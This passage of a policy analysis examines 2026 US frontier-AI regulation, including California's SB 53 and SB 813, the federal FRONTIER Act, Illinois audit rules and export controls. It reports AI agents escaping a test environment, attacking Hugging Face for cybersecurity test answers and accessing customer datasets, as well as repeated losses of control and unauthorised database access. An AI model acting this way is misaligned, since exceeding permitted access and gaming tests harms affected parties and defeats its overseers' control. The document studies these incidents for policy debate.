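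He also thought that federal rules could fix a weakness of SB 53. In his view, xAI complied with the California law by publishing a framework that described its precautions in cursory terms, and the state had no realistic way to demand more. Commerce could demand more under its power to set a minimum quality for frameworks. He wanted the federal government to start building expertise at once, because that would take years and an emergency might not leave enough time. As an example of the government acting without that expertise, he cited its use of export controls that same month to force a newly released Anthropic model off the market.

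### Why Bullock opposed it anyway

Bullock still thought the draft would do more harm than good as written, because it preempted too much state law. He would have accepted federal rules on disclosure, incidents and audits that replaced only state rules on the same subjects. He thought most AI safety advocates would either support that or stop opposing the bill.

Two phrases in the draft caused the trouble. It defined "development" to include choosing training objectives, training or fine-tuning a model, and deciding before release whether the model is safe enough. No existing preemption statute uses the other phrase, "specifically regulating", so nobody knows exactly how courts would read it. A court could apply a facial test and ask only whether a state law names AI development as its subject. Bullock instead expected a functional test, based on what the law does in practice.

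He drew on *National Meat Association v. Harris*, a Supreme Court case about a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. The Court held that the sales ban in effect regulated slaughterhouse operations, because otherwise any state could evade preemption by rewriting its rules as sales bans.

The same reasoning could apply to a state law on chatbots for children. If a company can comply by adding a filter to the finished product, the law probably regulates what happens after release and would stay in force. If the company can comply only by retraining the model, a judge might find that the law regulates development, even if its text never mentions training. Bullock thought some state chatbot laws, including Idaho's, were in doubt for this reason. He was almost certain that the draft would displace both California's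 training data law, AB 2013, which xAI is challenging, and a Texas law that forbids developing AI systems with the intent to produce child sexual abuse material. The draft had no child safety provisions to replace such laws.

He worried more about laws that did not yet exist, because states would be unable to respond to new dangers from 2027 to 2029, when models would be more capable. The clause would expire after three years, but Bullock feared that a framework designed for 2026 might last indefinitely, because Congress finds it much harder than states do to pass laws. He would rather risk some premature state laws than go three years without one that turns out to be necessary. Ball preferred to risk the three-year gap because he worried that states would legislate too early.

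Trahan's office showed some willingness to address Bullock's other complaints. The draft protected whistleblowers only if they reported a violation of federal law, even though the most dangerous work at an AI company may be legal. It also covered in detail what auditors could examine, but included little about what would happen if they found a company's safeguards inadequate. CAISI could penalise a company for failing to hire an auditor, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's findings.

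Other supporters of regulation thought less of the federal half of the bargain than Bullock did. The House Democrats' AI commission said the draft did not "meet the enormity of the moment". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

### A test for the free-market critics

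The draft removed the state laws but replaced them with heavier regulation than SB 53. Market-liberal analysts who mainly objected to California governing the country therefore had reason to prefer the draft, while those who mainly objected to government judging safety plans had reason to prefer SB 53.

The critics' writing from before June 2026 suggests what each would like and dislike in the draft, though none of it assesses the draft itself. Thierer had asked for nearly everything in its structure: preemption of state rules on development, a larger role for CAISI, and possibly federal transparency rules. The draft's mandatory audits fit less well with his views. He had found Cruz's idea of a voluntary safe harbour with audits promising, but in his testimony he called compulsory audits for algorithmic bias cumbersome and confusing.

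The three-year limit and the disclosure duties match Ball's proposal. By February 2026 he also thought private bodies should eventually check what AI labs reported, which is roughly the job of an IVO. But he had objected to the audits in early versions of SB 53. He also distrusted official judgment of safeguards, and letting the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for safety frameworks would come close to that.

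Chilson objected that SB 53's costs outweighed its benefits. Imposing the same duties through federal law would not change that, and audits would add to the costs. Only the preemption clause could make the benefits greater than the costs for him, if it spared companies enough expensive state laws. TechFreedom's position on a federal exchange is harder to infer because the letter it signed against RAISE left open whether it would accept disclosure alone.

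The libertarian Cato Institute returned to the subject after the November elections. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, warned that members of the incoming Congress had an appetite for "heavy-handed AI regulation". But any bill would have to survive a presidential veto, which Londono saw as a chance for a light federal law that addressed the main concerns. Londono thus accepts that some federal legislation could be worthwhile, without endorsing the Obernolte and Trahan version, but relies on the president to keep the law light. A federal ceiling protects companies from legislators in Sacramento and Albany, but a later Congress and president could keep the ceiling and make the federal duties much heavier.

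### Where the bill stands

On 23 July 2026 Obernolte and Trahan, joined by two more Republicans and two more Democrats, introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the larger draft. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) sets out its tiers. The bill covers models above 10^26 operations, a threshold regulators could change. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework and report incidents, and the very largest would also have to retain licensed IVOs. State attorneys general could choose to receive the incident reports, so the states would keep some access to information even under a federal system.

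Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors' summary promises uniform national standards that would avoid a patchwork of state rules. National standards can do that only if they displace the state ones, so the dispute over how much to preempt continues with the bill in its new form. A clause that preempted only state rules on disclosure, incidents and audits would be close to the exchange Bullock said he could accept.

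The FRONTIER Act has moved slowly. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists its introduction and its referral to two House committees, but no later action. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, wanted a committee to amend and vote on the bill in September. He also wanted to add rules on containing AI systems, after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that no AI bill that had cleared committee had reached the House floor by 17 September. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

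## Do disclosure laws lead to heavier regulation?

While the FRONTIER Act waits in committee, states have kept passing AI laws. An analyst who finds SB 53 acceptable in itself might still oppose it for fear that it will lead to stricter laws. Suppose a disclosure law costs a company $250,000 a year, and a stricter law that could block its models would cost it $20 million a year. If passing the disclosure law makes the stricter one 5 percentage points more likely, it adds $1 million a year to the company's expected costs, four times the cost of complying with the disclosure law itself. If it makes the stricter law 5 points less likely, expected costs fall by the same amount.

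### Two predictions

AI companies made the pessimistic prediction before SB 53 passed. Albergotti reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had warned legislators they could be creating the "CEQA of AI innovation". CEQA is the California Environmental Quality Act, which Governor Ronald Reagan signed in 1970. It makes public agencies study and publish a project's environmental effects before approving it. Opponents of new housing learned to use this seemingly harmless requirement to tie up projects in court for years.

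CEQA is a fair comparison because it too largely imposes a duty to produce information. But neighbours and private groups can sue under CEQA, whereas only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, as the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) noted. A private plaintiff might try to get around that limit by suing under California's unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful business practices in general.

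Testing the prediction requires explaining how a disclosure law would lead to a stricter one. The disclosure law could give an agency a role that the agency then wants to expand. Legislators could also reuse its legal definitions in later bills, or cite failures disclosed under it. A stricter law passed later would be weak evidence on its own, since it might have passed anyway.

Optimists predict that disclosure will satisfy the demand for action and give legislators evidence against unnecessary rules. Ball and Kokotajlo had made the argument about evidence in their 2024 proposal. But Ball did not expect SB 53 to calm the public's fears, and Kokotajlo saw disclosure as preparation for stronger rules and hoped it would lead to them, which is roughly the outcome OpenAI feared.

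### SB 53's first eleven months

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the safety frameworks companies have published under it vary widely. Bullock found xAI's cursory. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI promises to rate each new model from one to three on four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

The public cannot yet see how many incidents companies have reported to California's Office of Emergency Services, because the office's first annual summary is not due until 2027. The quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments are confidential. Nothing public suggests that the office has sought more power, so there is no evidence from California so far for the prediction that agencies will seek it. New York will be a better test, because its new office can write rules from January 2027.

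The law's most visible result is a series of accusations by the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. In February, Fortune (2026) reported the group's claim that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework at the time called for safeguards to stop models with high cyber risk from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and the group said OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI told Fortune that the framework required these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, but it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

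By September the group was alleging at least three violations that year. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published none of its promised ratings for the preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and placed Astra in that policy's highest category for cyber risk. According to the Midas Project, the policy does not assess loss of control.

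If a court found one violation in each of those three releases, the penalties could reach $3 million. In February the Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but there appear to have been no public penalties under SB 53 by early December.

Outsiders can make these accusations because SB 53 turned a voluntary document into a binding one. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that the alleged breach was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". Legislators who want a stricter law could cite such accusations, but the accusations also give companies a reason to promise less. Nobody can accuse xAI of withholding a rating for loss of control if its framework never offers one, so a vague framework is legally safer than OpenAI's detailed one.

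### The break-in that nobody had to report

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that hundreds of agents worked together for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) put the number of agents at about 700. The agents accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they had been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

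OpenAI did not have to report any of this under SB 53. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state considered the attack below the law's threshold. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), and nobody was hurt. The law's only category for near misses covers models that deceive their developers, and under the state's reading it did not apply either. RAISE as passed would probably have covered the attack, because its reporting duty included more kinds of near miss.

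The gap soon led to calls for a stronger law. Wiener said choosing the narrower bill over SB 1047 had been a mistake. Mackenzie Arnold, head of US policy at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), used an event the institute co-hosted on 24 August to call for mandatory incident reporting and the power to investigate serious cases.

OpenAI asked for changes too, less than a year after its warning about CEQA. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), it was the first major AI lab to do so. It wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It defined these narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise that organisation's confidential information. Such a narrow amendment might also prevent a broader one.

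The pessimists expected reports filed under SB 53 to supply the case for stricter rules. These demands instead came after OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the attack and legislators learned that their law had missed it. Without SB 53, the attack would have made the same headlines, and the demand for a law might have been even stronger.

Opposing disclosure because legislators might learn of failures is also awkward. Publishing the details of minor failures should help show that they are minor, while keeping serious ones secret delays rules that may be justified. The argument works only for someone who expects legislators to overreact to accurate information. They might, but Ball expects the opposite, that better information would restrain them.

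### California sues under older laws

California's strongest response to the attack has come through the courts. The state announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The state sued on 16 November. The complaint's caption cites the unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53.

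The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its internal policies. It also says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reported that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. No court has yet tested these allegations.

The unfair competition law allows a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. The court could also count misleading statements to customers separately, which could make the total much larger. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, but only for breaches of its own duties. The state is also asking for court orders to stop the practices and remove the danger, which would affect OpenAI far more than either penalty.

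The case supports the free-market argument that general laws already reach AI companies, but it also exposes a weakness in that argument. The state sued four months after the attack, and it says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the accusation that the company obstructed the investigation. If OpenAI had been required to report near misses, the state might have had much of the information it sought without a subpoena.

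Four days before the state sued, several nonprofits filed a broader case against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists other incidents from 2026, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits are using the courts to stop development, which is very close to what OpenAI feared when it mentioned CEQA. But they could have sued under that law even if SB 53 had never existed.

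### Auditors in Illinois and California

Illinois provides the best evidence for the pessimists. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it is the first state law to make large frontier developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later. Latham & Watkins reported that only the state's Attorney General can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

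Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the act as using the "same core regulatory template" as SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. So Illinois legislators borrowed California's legal terms and then added a duty that California had rejected. They also had reason to expect the law to matter elsewhere, since Dougherty (2026) reported lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market.

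However, the idea of an audit is older than SB 53. SB 1047 and the original RAISE bill both included one, so Illinois revived a proposal that had failed elsewhere. A compliance audit also doesn't change how strict a developer's own plan is. For instance, an auditor could report that OpenAI had failed to publish the ratings it promised, but would have no such promise to check at a company with a vaguer framework.

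The audits may also turn out to be lenient. The act calls only for "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and for auditors with "demonstrated competence", wording that Bullock found vague, and it gives no agency express authority to define those phrases. Auditors of plans to prevent an AI catastrophe also lack the generations of experience that helped accountants agree on how to audit a company's books.

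California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026 (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). By January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating private auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs), and procedures for suspending those that do poor work or have conflicts of interest. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. CIO Dive reported that Newsom also signed a companion bill, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

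SB 813 does not require any developer to hire an IVO. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, called it a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. But the act gives companies one incentive to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court must treat an audit done to a recognised standard as relevant, though not conclusive. Once cautious companies get audits for that reason, a plaintiff could ask why a less cautious company did not.

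SB 53 is unlikely to have caused this law. FastDemocracy's *SB 813* shows that McNerney introduced the bill on 21 February 2025, when SB 53 contained no duty to publish or report anything. The bill also became milder as it moved through the legislature. When the Senate passed it by 31 votes to 7 in January 2026, its title still referred to a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission. The signed act creates no commission, and the Senate approved the final text by 37 votes to 0.

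Yet the California and Illinois laws together could lead to heavier regulation than either would alone. Starting on 1 January 2028, Illinois will require audits without licensing the auditors, while California will designate auditors without requiring audits. A company could hire a California IVO to do its Illinois audit. If that works, a California legislator could propose mandatory audits without facing the objection raised in 2025, that there were too few qualified auditors. This combination is better evidence of a slippery slope than anything SB 53 has produced by itself.

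Verification could also cost much more than disclosure. Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, reported that the evaluator METR needed the equivalent of $400,000 in AI usage, which OpenAI paid for, to investigate the Hugging Face attack. That is nearly as much as Rinehart's highest estimate for a company's first year of work under RAISE. Albergotti took it as a sign that oversight may be too expensive, and thought laws like SB 813 would be out of date almost immediately. But $400,000 is 0.08 per cent of a company's revenue if it earns $500 million, and SB 813 at least requires the agency to keep revising its criteria.

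### Where stricter rules failed

New York moved in the opposite direction from Illinois when Hochul had most of RAISE replaced with California's text, so borrowing another state's language can make a law milder as well as stricter. Without SB 53, she would have had no ready-made alternative, although she might still have vetoed RAISE or weakened it another way.

State bills have followed a similar pattern. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared six state bills with European rules and voluntary industry commitments. It found that the most demanding bills had failed and that more modest ones, which mirrored what companies already did, had become law. None of the newer bills it examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York included SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut down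 their models. Mandatory audits remained in Illinois and in a Michigan bill that was not close to passing.

This finding is good evidence that disclosure laws don't quickly lead to licensing, but it rests on only three enacted laws. CSIS counted the Illinois act as light-touch even though it requires the audits that California and New York had dropped. An analyst who considers audits heavy regulation would see the three laws as an escalation. The comparison also ends in June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face.

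### Mythos and the timing of the laws

Stricter rules might have come in 2026 regardless of what California did in 2025. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help, and restricted its release. According to Bullock, the policy debate has changed remarkably since that announcement. Trahan wrote that it had motivated her to support the Great American AI Act, whose draft also required audits.

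| Date | Event | Relation to SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | McNerney introduces SB 813 | SB 53 has no disclosure duties yet |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | |
| December 2025 | Hochul signs RAISE after agreeing a rewrite | Copies SB 53 and drops stricter duties |
| April 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos | None |
| 12 June 2026 | Federal government restricts access to Anthropic's models | None |
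| 6 July 2026 | Pritzker signs Illinois SB 315 | Copies SB 53 and adds audits |
| Late July 2026 | The attack on Hugging Face becomes public | Outside SB 53's reporting duty |
| 9 September 2026 | Newsom signs SB 813 | Adds voluntary verification |
| 16 November 2026 | California sues OpenAI | Relies on older, general laws |

The escaped agents cannot explain the Illinois law, because Pritzker signed it before the public knew about them. Mythos and the example of SB 53 could both have helped it pass. SB 813 had cleared the Senate before either event, but the incidents may have eased its final passage. When Newsom signed it, McNerney cited that week's news about the dangers of AI agents, Washington's failure to act, and the advice of the governor's expert group.

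Anthropic announced in April what Mythos could do, though no law required it to, and the announcement did more to change federal policy than anything a company is known to have filed under SB 53. This fits the pessimists' prediction that officials who learn of a danger will want more control over it, but not the claim that a disclosure statute starts the process. Ball and Kokotajlo hoped that published evidence would discourage needless rules, but that was unlikely in a year when the most important evidence was alarming.

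### Federal controls without a disclosure law

The Trump administration had spent months trying to block state AI laws when it began to consider controls of its own. After Mythos, the president's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, said the administration was studying an order to ensure that models with major security implications had been "proven safe" before release. The June order was milder. CSIS describes it as a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to models before release. CAISI, which already had agreements to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI, signed similar ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

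On 12 June the Commerce Department went much further. It used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Bullock wrote that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw Fable from everyone. He argued that officials, apparently caught by surprise, had created a "de facto licensing regime" under powers not designed for AI and without due process for the company. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reported that the models returned on 1 July and that OpenAI had limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

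These were the heaviest controls that any American government had placed on the release of a frontier model, and they did not grow out of a disclosure law. Contrary to the slippery-slope argument, Bullock thought the lack of a federal framework had left officials to improvise, and that Congress should set clear rules instead. He may be right, but a framework would not necessarily have restrained officials. An administration worried enough to use export controls in June could have used them even with a statute in place.

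Juan Londono of the Cato Institute had objected to the change of direction two weeks before the June controls. In the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026), he criticised officials who wanted to regulate AI "like an FDA drug" and called the administration's retreat from its light-touch policy a "textbook overcorrection". He compared AI to the early internet, when no regulator could have foreseen the online businesses that a permissive policy would allow. The comparison is weaker for a model that can break into computer networks, because that harm was already foreseeable, and Londono himself accepted that such models could let an amateur criminal launch a large attack.

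Londono still wanted someone to check the companies' claims, but he thought CAISI's voluntary agreements already gave the public some assurance that outsiders had validated them. His position on verification is closer to SB 813, which makes it available without requiring it, than to Illinois's approach. But free-market analysts disagree even about voluntary verification, since the Abundance Institute opposed SB 813 in the legislature.

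He also made his own slippery-slope argument, predicting that if the administration abandoned its approach over Mythos, it would probably impose harsher rules when more powerful models arrived. The June controls make that prediction more plausible than OpenAI's warning about SB 53, because federal officials have now shown that they can take a model off the market without a new law from Congress. SB 53 gives California no such power, and legislators who wanted it would have to overcome the objections that defeated SB 1047.
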